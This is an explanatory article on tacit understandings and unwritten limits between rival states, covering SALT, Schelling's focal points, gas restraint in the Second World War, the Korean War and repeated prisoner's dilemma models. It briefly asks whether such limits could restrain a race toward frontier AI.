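# Tacit understandings and unwritten limits between rival states, and whether they could restrain military and frontier AI

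## What is a tacit understanding between rival states?

On 4 March 1981 the US State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" SALT II so long as the Soviet Union reciprocated. The Senate had never ratified this 1979 treaty, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments said they would keep to its limits, though no treaty in force required them to.

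Rival states often hold back from things they could do because each expects the other to hold back too. A tacit understanding is a limit of this kind that the states have not written into any agreed text and that is visible only in their conduct. An informal agreement is a deal that governments have made explicitly, orally or in writing, without giving it the status of a treaty. The distinction is blurry in practice, and scholars often discuss the two together. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied.

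### From silent restraint to treaties

At one end of the range, the governments say nothing to each other. A state at war may refrain from using chemical weapons in the hope that its opponent will do the same. Lipson's example is from the last years of Bretton Woods, the post-war regime of fixed exchange rates. The United States stood ready to exchange dollars for gold, and European central banks held far more dollars than they tried to convert, though they had signed no agreement to hold back. As Lipson tells it, the system collapsed when Germany and France stopped holding back because they believed Washington had abandoned its own tacit commitment to restrain inflation and avoid large external deficits. These governments were allies, but rivals can also end up accusing each other of breaking promises that neither side stated.

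Matched unilateral statements are a little further along. Each government declares its own restraint, and the two declarations correspond. The SALT I Interim Agreement, which capped missile launchers, expired in 1977. The American Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, and the Soviet Foreign Minister, Andrei Gromyko, then each stated that his government would keep observing it during the SALT II talks. *SALT I Issue*, a 1986 memorandum by Linhard and Kraemer of the National Security Council staff, explains that the two sides deliberately avoided identical wording so that nobody could mistake the statements for a legally binding agreement. The precaution makes sense because, as Lipson observes, international law treats virtually all commitments between states, oral or written, as binding. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records similar promises about SALT II,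 one by President Carter in 1980 and a corresponding one by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

Oral deals are explicit but leave little trace. One such deal ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and Washington secretly told Moscow that it "expected" to remove its own from Turkey and Italy. A joint declaration is more public. Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, and declared their determination to act in accordance with it. Its text also ruled out registering it with the United Nations, where states register treaties, and Lipson calls it a "nonbinding bargain". The most formal agreements are treaties, such as the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

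Only silent restraint is tacit in the full sense. Oral deals and joint declarations are informal agreements, because the parties have told each other what they are promising. Matched statements fall on the border. The declarations themselves are explicit, but nobody has agreed to the link between them, and that link is tacit. (The SALT statements are a less pure case than most, since the numbers that both sides kept to came out of a text they had negotiated together.)

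### Bargaining through conduct

States arrive at such limits partly by acting and watching for a response. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, gave the usual definition: a state bargains tacitly with another when it tries to manipulate the other's policy choices through its own behaviour rather than by relying on formal or informal diplomatic exchanges. The process is tacit because the state communicates through its actions, and it is bargaining rather than coercion because the state can get the outcome it wants only if the other side cooperates voluntarily. Their examples extend well beyond arms, and include a government in financial trouble that adopts an austerity programme to persuade foreign banks to keep lending.

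Downs and Rocke also cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin, which shows what a deliberate attempt at tacit bargaining might look like. The United States would build 400 small single-warhead missiles and meanwhile put half of its nuclear forces temporarily out of action. It would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth on half its Minuteman missile silos and mothball half its bombers. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the reduction permanent if Moscow did. The invitation is diplomatic speech, but the United States would persuade Moscow mainly by disabling its own forces first. Downs and Rocke allow for such mixtures. States rarely bargain purely by conduct or purely by negotiation, and the theory applies more closely the more they rely on conduct.

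A tacit understanding is one possible result of tacit bargaining. Because the terms are unstated, the limit usually has to be a focal point, an outcome so conspicuous that each side expects the other to expect it, such as a line on a map. A sphere of influence is a region over which one great power claims control and from which it excludes rivals. Those rivals may come to respect the boundary without ever conceding the claim. A red line is a boundary whose crossing a state says or signals it will not accept. It is more one-sided, since the state that draws it need not limit itself in any way. Mutual limits usually rest on reciprocity, the practice of answering restraint with restraint and a breach with a breach. Reciprocity depends in turn on the detection lag, the time between a breach and the other side's response. If the lag is long enough, a state that cheats may gain all it wanted before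 the other side responds.

### Why governments choose informality

No court can reliably make a state keep its word, so much depends on what the state would lose by breaking it. Treaties raise that loss because, Lipson argues, a government that ratifies one is by long convention publicly staking its national reputation on keeping it. The legal scholar Guzman therefore finds it puzzling that states so often choose weaker forms of agreement, or leave out the monitoring and dispute procedures that would make their promises easier to believe. Lipson's answer is that weaker forms are useful because governments can conclude informal bargains quickly, keep them secret, avoid ratification, and change or renounce them without much ceremony.

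Informal bargains can be much quicker to reach than treaties. Negotiators needed more than two years for SALT I, seven for SALT II and eight for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, according to figures that Lipson takes from Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's arms control director. But informal bargains are quick largely because the parties leave things out. They seldom specify what counts as a breach or what should happen when circumstances change, which makes their promises hard to rely on. Lipson gives the example of American and Israeli intelligence, which exchanged information and also spied on each other. Even a series of informal accords, beginning with a secret one in 1951, left it unclear which spying each side would tolerate and which it would regard as betrayal.

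Secrecy let the Kennedy administration make its concession over Turkey without appearing to give way. It also meant that the administration staked little of its public reputation on the promise and that outsiders could not establish who had promised what to whom. Secrecy can also cause problems at home. In the early Cold War, the State Department quietly assured Congress that Western European governments were helping with the American trade embargo, but a hard-line Congress dismissed the assurances as self-serving.

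Avoiding ratification is attractive in the United States, where a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. But without ratification, nobody can be sure how much of the government is committed to the promise. An international lawyer would say the State Department's 1981 wording plainly committed the country. Yet the Reagan administration argued about it for another year, until the President said in a speech (Reagan Library, 1982) that the United States would refrain from undercutting existing agreements "so long as the Soviet Union shows equal restraint". Even then, Lipson notes, neither Congress nor the courts had to treat his words as binding.

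Each government gains flexibility only by allowing its rival the same freedom. In May 1986 Linhard and Kraemer advised that there was "no legal impediment" to ceasing to observe SALT I. The President's national security adviser approved their recommendation on 27 May, and the White House announced the change of policy later that day. A rival that knows a limit can be dropped within a day has good reason to prepare for that, and its preparations may look like a breach.

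States can break formal treaties too. Saddam Hussein declared Iraq's 1975 border agreement with Iran null and void, although its text called the frontiers "permanent and final". A state already known for breaking promises risks little by signing another one. Formal and informal promises therefore differ in degree, and it is uncertain by how much. Koremenos (2014) remarked that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested the claims of Lipson, or of Downs and Rocke, about leaving cooperation informal. She also quotes the legal scholar Jacob Cogan, who wrote that informal arrangements let states take account of differences in power "when those differences cannot be acknowledged formally". This further motive applies with some force to great powers.

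### A text without an understanding

Writing down unwritten limits might make them less vague. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this on 29 May 1972, when President Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement in Moscow. *Basic Principles of Relations*, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, commits the two powers to "always exercise restraint in their mutual relations" and to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. They recognise that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" is inconsistent with these aims, and they base their relationship on "peaceful coexistence".

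Both leaders had signed the declaration and its wording was explicit, but the two governments understood it differently. In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence ruled out war between the two blocs but allowed continued struggle elsewhere, including support for revolutionary movements. The Soviet side had drafted the declaration. According to *Superpower Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, the Americans accepted it without significant changes, and it concealed conflicts of interest without resolving them. Lipson objects that the text seemed to show American agreement with the Soviet view of coexistence and of competition in other regions, when there was no such agreement. The political scientist Alexander George called such elements "a pseudoagreement".

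Bowker and Williams, whose history of détente Lipson cites, argue that Washington saw the relaxation of tension as a way to manage the growth of Soviet power, while Moscow saw it as an opportunity to use that power more actively in the Third World. Soviet involvement in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan then destroyed American support for the policy. The historian Raymond Garthoff thought the Soviet moves were opportunistic and not part of a strategy, but he agreed about their effect. Neither side could show that a particular shipment of arms or troops had broken a promise of "restraint". George (1986), in *US-Soviet Global Rivalry*, concluded that such general principles and codes of conduct were not workable, and recommended that the superpowers develop norms case by case.

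States can also come to expect more of each other than their written agreements require. Britain's entente agreements with France, which began in 1904, settled colonial disputes and contained no promise to fight. By 1906 the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wrote that they had "created in France a belief that we shall support" the French in war, and that the French would never forgive Britain if it stood aside. Britain had acquired something close to an obligation that was not in the documents. Whether two states share an expectation is therefore a separate question from whether they have signed anything. The main evidence is how they act and how each reacts when the other departs from the expectation.

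### Restraint that only looks mutual

Conduct is ambiguous evidence of a tacit understanding, however. Two states may both refrain from building a weapon simply because it is expensive and works poorly. Each would then refrain whatever the other did, so their restraint involves no understanding. Lipson distinguishes tacit cooperation from such cases by the risk each side takes. Each accepts a risk because it expects the other to accept an equivalent one, and each would be worse off if it alone held back. He warns against calling every stable pattern of shared expectations cooperation, since it may be "nothing more than unilateral maximizing", which involves no such risk.

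The philosopher Jon Elster, on whom Lipson draws, offers a way to tell habit from cooperation after the event. A state is surprised when its rival departs from a mere habit, but when the rival fails to return a favour, the state regrets having done it. Regret indicates cooperation because it shows that the state gave something up by holding back. The test is good in principle, but it requires knowledge of motives that governments have reason to disguise. Historians still disagree, for example, about whether the American missiles in Turkey were part of a bargain. Some hold that they were not, because the United States would soon have withdrawn them anyway. Lipson thinks they were, and adds that a clever negotiator can present as a concession something he had already decided to do.

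Deterrence also produces restraint, but a deterred state holds back because its rival threatens consequences that would outweigh the gain. The rival need not give up anything in return, whereas in a tacit understanding both sides give something up. A tacit understanding also involves a threat, because a state that breaks the limit can expect the other to break it too. But that threat is only to withdraw one's own restraint, while deterrence usually threatens some further harm. Many real cases contain both. Two armies that leave their chemical weapons unused may be honouring a limit, fearing retaliation, or doubting that gas would help them, and the three look alike from outside. The reason still affects how long the restraint lasts. If one army acquired good protection against gas, fear of retaliation would stop restraining it, but a limit that it valued for its own sake might survive.

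### Why the question arises for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run them. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task, although since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, though nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. A government that takes the possibility seriously has a reason both to race and to want its rivals to stop. States have looked for mutual limits in such situations before.

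Treaties may be too slow to limit AI, because the nuclear treaties took years to negotiate and AI developers replace their leading models within months. The United States and China have discussed AI but have not concluded a treaty to limit it, so for now any restraint between them has to rest on informal agreement, tacit understanding or deterrence. Advocates of deterrence have proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which each state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

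## How do rivals settle on a limit without negotiating it?

Two states that restrain themselves without discussing it still have to arrive at the same limit. If one takes a river as the line and the other takes a mountain range fifty miles beyond it, their troops will probably meet somewhere in between. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the standard account of how rivals do this. Its third chapter covers people who want the same thing but cannot talk to each other, then people who also have conflicting interests, and finally limited war.

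### Guessing what the other will guess

Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The wife will go where she expects her husband to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on without end. He therefore cannot predict where she will go just by thinking harder about her.

The couple can escape it if the store has a focal point, a meeting place obvious to both. The place need not be convenient or sensible, but it helps a great deal if it is the only one of its kind. A lost-and-found counter is little use if the store has several. Schelling tested this with maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. People went to the crossroads when the map had only one and many houses. Most chose the house when it was the only one among many crossroads. On one such map, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four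 who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Thomas Schelling gave small groups of respondents puzzles in which they had to match a partner's answer without communicating. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. The respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which Schelling thought might explain the choice of station. A focal point, the answer each party expects the other to choose, depends on what the parties know and on what they know about each other, so two governments with little shared history may not see the same one.

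These puzzles have several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing only his own choice. Both players going to the station is one, and both going to the Empire State Building is another. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) describes the focal point effect, in which anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one equilibrium can make them expect it, and once they expect it, each does best by playing his part.

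### Why the worse-off side accepts

Rivals want different things, however. Suppose the parachutists dislike walking and the only landmark is close to one of them. The other would prefer a fairer meeting place but has no way to propose one, so he must either walk the whole distance or fail to meet his partner. Schelling concluded that he will usually walk, because he knows his partner expects him to.

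Myerson illustrates the logic with a game in which two people, A and B, arrive at the same piece of property and each can claim it or defer. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B claims | B defers |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims** | −1, −1 | 9, 0 |
| **A defers** | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |

If B is sure that A will claim, B gets 0 by deferring and −1 by claiming, so B defers and A takes everything. The reverse, in which B claims and A defers, is just as stable. The payoffs don't determine which of the two will occur, but a custom that A is the owner can. Without such a custom, there is a third equilibrium, in which each claims with a probability of nine in ten. They then clash 81 per cent of the time, and each gets 0 on average. B therefore does no worse under a custom that favours A than with no custom, although B would prefer the opposite custom.

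Schelling also ran informal experiments on games of this kind. In the one closest to war, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible without a clash, and had to draw a line on a map for their troops to occupy. If the lines overlapped or left a sizeable gap, the troops would fight. On one side, 14 out of 22 players drew their line exactly along the river, as did 14 out of 23 on the other. Schelling reports that the 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. (These totals leave 17, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.) In another game, two players could share $100 if their separate written claims totalled no more than that, and 36 out of 40 claimed $50. When both players had to name the same side of a coin, and heads paid A $3 and B only $2, 16 out of 22 A's and 15 out of 22 B's still chose heads.

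Schelling called his respondents an "unscientific sample", and some of the results are weaker than they first look. Two commanders paired at random would both have chosen the river only about four times in ten, which is far better than guessing, but a real army would want better odds. Two coin players would have matched about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had chosen by tossing a coin.

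### What controlled tests found

Economists have since repeated such games under controlled conditions and with real money. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews the results. When every outcome pays both players the same, people find focal points easily, as Schelling thought. They have much more trouble when the payoffs are unequal.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, offered pairs of players two options labelled X and Y. With equal payoffs of $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. When one player got $5 and the other $5.10, with X favouring one and Y the other, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. It was 46 per cent when the larger prize was $6 and 47 per cent when it was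 $10. In these last two games, most players chose the option that paid them more. Higher stakes do not seem to solve this problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes helped players to coordinate only when the payoffs were equal.

A letter on a screen is a weak cue, though. In 2013, Isoni, Sugden and two other colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembles a territorial dispute. Two players each had a base on a grid and claimed discs of different value. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games each base had a disc close to it, and in others the positions favoured neither player. The table gives the players' expected earnings as a percentage of the money available.

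| Value of the two discs | One disc near each base | Positions neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4 | 46.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8 | 48.6 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9 | 35.0 |

Geography helped players coordinate when they had similar amounts at stake, but hardly helped when one had ten times as much at stake as the other. A later experiment separated the effects of inequality and conflict of interest. Players coordinated better when one of them was bound to earn more whatever happened than when they disagreed about which outcome to choose. Conflict of interest is therefore the main obstacle, although inequality also makes coordination somewhat harder.

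Two other results in the review are relevant to states. Groups of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging because governments decide in groups. Indian players followed a cue towards an unequal outcome more readily than American players, who responded more to a cue towards an equal one. Most of these experiments allowed only a single simultaneous choice. Armies can usually see where the other side has stopped and adjust, which should make a shared limit easier to find than in a laboratory.

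### Differences in kind

Schelling concluded that in limited war, the terms of an unspoken agreement must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. A retreating army that stops at a river can expect its opponent to believe that it means to stay there. If it stops half a mile further back, in open country, nothing distinguishes that place from the next half mile, so the opponent will expect it to keep retreating. The same problem arises in bargaining over money. Someone who demanded 60 per cent and has come down to 50 can hold there, but if he drops to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding.

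His second conclusion is that the parties must accept an outcome that depends largely on the situation. The only limit that each side can expect the other to accept may be unfair to one of them or needlessly inconvenient for both. The later experiments weaken this conclusion more than the first, because players often refused the smaller share even when refusing cost both of them money. It probably holds best where both sides fear the consequences of having no limit far more than they dislike the one available.

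Schelling did not claim to show how often rivals succeed. He thought the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War and the limits on the war in Korea were better evidence that war can be limited than all his reasoning.

### Gas in the Second World War

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, and none of them used it as a weapon against the others. The limit covered only combat. In its camps, Germany murdered millions of Jews and other prisoners, many of them with gas. Schelling described the limit as a largely tacit agreement that had antecedents. The main one was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war but let states make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use gas against any state that used it first. Germany also ratified the Protocol, but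 the United States did not until 1975. In September 1939 Britain and France announced that they would observe it if Germany did, and Germany gave a similar assurance.

The limit was therefore not purely tacit, since the belligerents had the Protocol and had exchanged statements. But the Protocol alone cannot explain their restraint. Italy was a party to it and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate in kind, whereas the main belligerents in Europe could, and they said so. Churchill warned in May 1942 that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against Germany. Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if an enemy did. The Allies kept gas close to the front so that they could retaliate. In December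 1943 German bombers sank an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The leaking gas killed many people, but neither side treated the disaster as the start of gas warfare.

Germany had some reason to expect an advantage, because it had produced thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun and the Allies had no equivalent. But German experts wrongly believed that the Allies had probably discovered nerve agents too, and this mistake may partly explain German restraint.

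Other explanations require no understanding between the two sides. Many officers disliked gas and doubted its value, because it contaminates ground that an advancing army needs to cross. The German army also relied heavily on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. When Churchill asked his staff in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they advised against it because they thought gas would slow the Allied advance in France and bring retaliation on British civilians. It is hard to say how much weight each reason carried.

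These explanations account for why governments wanted to avoid gas, and Schelling's theory accounts for the form their restraint took. The belligerents might have allowed gas against soldiers but not civilians, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer. But each would have raised questions about where and how much gas was allowed, which the two sides could not settle while fighting each other. "No gas" raised very few such questions, so it was the only limit a government could see that its enemy was likely to recognise.

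### The limits of the Korean War

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American-led forces under the United Nations flag drove the invaders back and advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. China then sent its army across the river, and the two sides fought until the armistice of July 1953, which left them close to where they had begun. Schelling pointed out that Korea's geography suited this result well. The country has sea on three sides and a river along most of the fourth. The 38th parallel was already familiar as the old boundary between North and South, and the narrow "waist" further north was a plausible alternative line.

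The Yalu River was the limit for American aircraft. A former US Air Force linguist, who monitored Soviet radio traffic from Seoul, recalls in American Heritage that the airfields just north of the river were off limits to bombing. Soviet, Chinese and North Korean fighters flew from those airfields, crossed the river to attack American planes, and returned. The rule was unfair to the American pilots, but an air campaign against selected bases inside China would have had no obvious boundary, so the Yalu fits Schelling's second conclusion well.

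The nearest equivalent on the other side was Japan. At the start of the war, according to Smithsonian Magazine, American jets could operate only from Japanese bases and had just 15 minutes over the battlefield before turning back. Those bases were valuable targets, but the communist side never bombed them. It is less clear whether it spared them on purpose. Its MiG-15 fighters lacked the range, and a raid by Soviet bombers would have brought Moscow openly into the war. The evidence for deliberate restraint is much better on the American side, although many writers treat the bases in Japan and the airfields in China as equivalent sanctuaries.

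The United States also refrained from using atomic weapons, although Truman told reporters in November 1950 that their use was under active consideration. Schelling thought the only line available was between atomic weapons and all others, because no limit on the size or targets of atomic bombs would have been obvious enough to be understood without being stated. The limit held after the war, but it is doubtful that the restraint was mutual, since the Soviet Union had first tested a bomb in 1949 and had very few to hold back. The United States also had its own reasons for restraint, including a lack of good targets in Korea, its allies' alarm, and the wish to keep its modest arsenal ready for a war in Europe.

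Some issues in Korea never became part of any such bargain. An essay on Schelling in Military Strategy Magazine gives the example of prisoners of war, whose repatriation terms both sides regarded as non-negotiable, though they accepted limits on much else. The same essay argues that his model wrongly leaves out passion and the possibility that one side will accept any loss to get what it wants. This is a fair objection to using the theory for prediction, but it matters less to his account of which limits rivals choose when they want one.

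### Soviet pilots and American silence

Both governments also acted as though American and Soviet forces were not fighting each other, although they were. From late 1950 until the spring of 1953, the Soviet Union secretly deployed an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people in Korea in air combat and anti-aircraft roles. They took part in every major air battle and, according to Soviet records, shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. These figures appear in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Austin Carson.

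Stalin took some care to conceal the Soviet pilots. He feared American strategic bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. The pilots wore Chinese uniforms and, according to the popular history site Weapons and Warfare, stayed away from the sea and from territory held by UN forces, where the enemy might capture them. The Americans soon found out. At the end of March 1951 the CIA (1951) reported the first acceptable evidence of Soviet pilots in action, based on intercepted conversations "in excellent Russian" between aircraft and ground controllers. By the following winter, American intelligence agencies were writing of a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union, according to Winter-Levy's (2019) *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*.

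Washington did not tell the American public that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, announced that China had become one of the world's major air powers, although American pilots had heard Russian on their radios and knew otherwise, according to The Washington Times (2003). The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Truman went along with the fiction that the pilots were Chinese to prevent an outcry at home.

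Carson built a theory on this episode in an article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), and then in his book *Secret Wars*. He argues that leaders who want to keep a war limited face two dangers. Hawks at home may force them to answer a provocation they would rather ignore, and each side may misread how far the other intends to go. Secrecy reduces both dangers. If the public does not know that Soviet pilots are killing Americans, it cannot demand revenge on the Soviet Union. Moscow also showed that it cared enough to fight but not enough to risk a general war when it hid its pilots, and Washington showed that it felt the same way by keeping the secret. Carson calls this "tacit collusion". He borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of a backstage, where performers can do things that would ruin the play if the audience saw them.

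The theory suggests that a limit can survive a breach that both governments know about, so long as neither admits it. In Korea, the United States and the Soviet Union preserved a rule against open combat between them, and their secret fighting had its own limits. They showed similar restraint after an accident. On 8 October 1950, two American jets made a navigational error and strafed an airfield inside the Soviet Union, some 60 miles from the Korean border. The United States punished the pilots, according to the Korean War Educator, and the incident did not lead to war.

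Carson's book tests the argument on 16 interventions in four wars and finds that it explains both the outcome and the process in 12 of them. The reviewers in Goddard's roundtable admire the work but have doubts. John Schuessler sees a tension in the theory, which requires escalation to be so costly that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough to worry them all. He asks why hawks would have so much influence if escalation were so obviously disastrous. Dan Reiter notes that secrecy is possible only when a small intervention is enough. China could not have rescued North Korea in late 1950 with a force small enough to hide, so it intervened massively and called its soldiers "volunteers". Washington also had a simpler motive for silence. Much of its evidence came from intercepted radio traffic, and publishing it would have shown Moscow how well the Americans could listen. That motive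 fits the early secrecy well, but it does not explain why officials went further and credited the flying to China.

### Proposing a limit alone

One rival can create a focal point by speaking first, even where geography or custom has not supplied one. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to choose the same one of five letters to win anything, and neither knew what the letters were worth to the other. One player proposed R, his own best letter, and the organiser then forbade any further communication. Although R paid them $2 and another letter would have paid $5, eight of the nine players who received the proposal chose R because they had no better way to guess what their partner would do.

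Isoni and colleagues describe a controlled experiment from 1993 in which two players preferred different outcomes. Without any messages, they reached the outcome that favoured the first player only 19 per cent of the time. When that player could send a single non-binding message about what he meant to do, the figure rose to 96 per cent. The message's effect depends on its being the only one. In a later experiment, both players could make and change their claims for 90 seconds, and they mostly looked for outcomes that wasted no money and divided it as evenly as possible. Cues in the layout affected only who got the larger share when an even division was impossible.

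Schelling argued that a proposal can work even if the other side rejects it. Suppose one passenger on a plane remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody on the ground below, he would head for the highest hill. His companion calls this a stupid idea. Then the engine fails and they parachute out separately. Both remember the hill, and each knows that the other does, so they will probably both climb it. The companion's objection showed that he had heard the proposal. He could have spoiled it only by naming a different place, which would have left them with two to choose from.

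A government may gain by announcing a limit in peacetime even if its rival refuses to discuss one. Schelling noted that Moscow might avoid all talk of limits on nuclear war because Washington would be more cautious if it believed that any such war would be total. But if war came anyway, both governments would urgently need a place to stop, and the limit Washington had announced might be the only one they both knew.

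## What makes a limit worth keeping when nobody enforces it?

Two rivals that have settled on the same limit may each still gain by crossing it while the other keeps to it. With no court to punish a breach, the limit holds only if each side expects to lose more from the consequences than it would gain from the breach.

### The price of a breach

Theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, which here means keeping to the limit, or to cheat. If both states keep to the limit, each gets R, and if both cheat, each gets P. If only one cheats, it gets T, the temptation payoff, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. T is the largest of the four, followed by R, P and S. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives them the illustrative values 5, 3, 1 and 0.

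| | B restrains itself | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that cheats scores 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also cheats. Cheating is the better choice either way, so two states that reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Repetition can change this, because cheating today may leave a state worse off later. Repetition does not help if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither has any reason to hold back in that round, so neither gains by holding back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But rival states rarely know when their rivalry will end.

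The discount factor d is the weight a state gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 partly because governments prefer benefits sooner, and partly because the relationship may end before the benefits arrive. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one period later and 0.81 if it comes two periods later. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − d), which is 10.

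Suppose that each state will keep to the limit until the other breaks it, and will then cheat for ever. If both restrain themselves, each gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T once and P from then on. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating while its rival still holds back, and the bottom is what it loses once the rival starts cheating too. With Axelrod's numbers the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 is well above that, so it has ample reason to hold back, since restraint is worth 30 to it compared with 14 for cheating.

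The condition can be met only if a state prefers mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Some states in an arms race may prefer mutual cheating, perhaps because they expect to win. Game theorists call this preference Deadlock. It makes the fraction larger than 1, so no amount of patience will produce restraint. An arms race does not reveal whether the states have this preference. As *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* points out, a race requires only that each side would rather see both build than reduce its arms alone.

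### How long a breach goes unnoticed

So far we have assumed that the rival responds in the very next period, which is realistic for some limits. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two states that spare each other's spy satellites because each could shoot down the other's in return. A government soon notices the loss of a satellite, but it may take years to discover a rival's secret weapons programme.

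If the detection lag is L periods, the cheat collects T for L periods before its payoff falls to P. The condition for restraint becomes

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Axelrod's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30. With a lag of six periods, cheating is worth 28.7, so the limit holds. A seventh period raises the value of cheating to 30.9, and the limit fails, even though neither state has become more aggressive or less patient.

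The next table gives the longest lag, in periods, that restraint survives under different assumptions. These numbers are illustrative too.

| Discount factor | Axelrod's payoffs | Mutual cheating costs less (P = 2) | Worse-off side of an unequal limit (R = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 40 | 28 |

A state that could live fairly comfortably with an open arms race has less to fear from retaliation, so its rival has to catch its violations sooner. Unequal limits are fragile for a similar reason. The state that gets less out of the limit has more to gain by breaking it, and the limit lasts only as long as that state wants to keep it. Fearon shows that when two states would suffer equally from a breakdown, an equal bargain is the easiest to enforce. A state that would suffer more than its rival will put up with worse terms. Schelling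 warns that rivals may have to accept an unfair line because it is the only one both can see, but such a line may be hard to keep.

A period in these models has no fixed length. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, suggest that if a state can detect a rival's move and respond within a week, the rivalry is best treated as a game played once a week. A state values next week's payoff almost as much as this week's, so quick detection has the same effect as greater patience. Fearon observes that if a state could detect and answer a breach instantly, its rival would gain nothing by cheating, and enforcement would no longer be a problem.

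### Seeing a breach that did not happen

Permanent retaliation keeps the algebra simple but would be a reckless policy, because one false alarm ends cooperation for good. If there is a 5 per cent chance in each period that one side sees a breach where there was none, the limit will more likely than not collapse within 14 periods. Downs and colleagues attribute false alarms to deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, the difficulty of interpreting what a rival does, and governments' imperfect control over their own forces.

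A milder strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. He published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. According to Axelrod, it succeeded because it never cheats first, retaliates when provoked, forgives once it has retaliated, and is easy for the other player to understand.

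The basic game, however, assumes that each player knows exactly what the other has just done. If states A and B are playing tit for tat and A mistakes B's restraint for cheating, A retaliates. B retaliates in the next period, just as A returns to restraint. They keep alternating in this way, and each gets an average payoff of 2.5 a period instead of 3. A second such mistake can leave both cheating at once. If states sometimes mistake restraint for cheating but never the reverse, two players of tit for tat will eventually cheat permanently.

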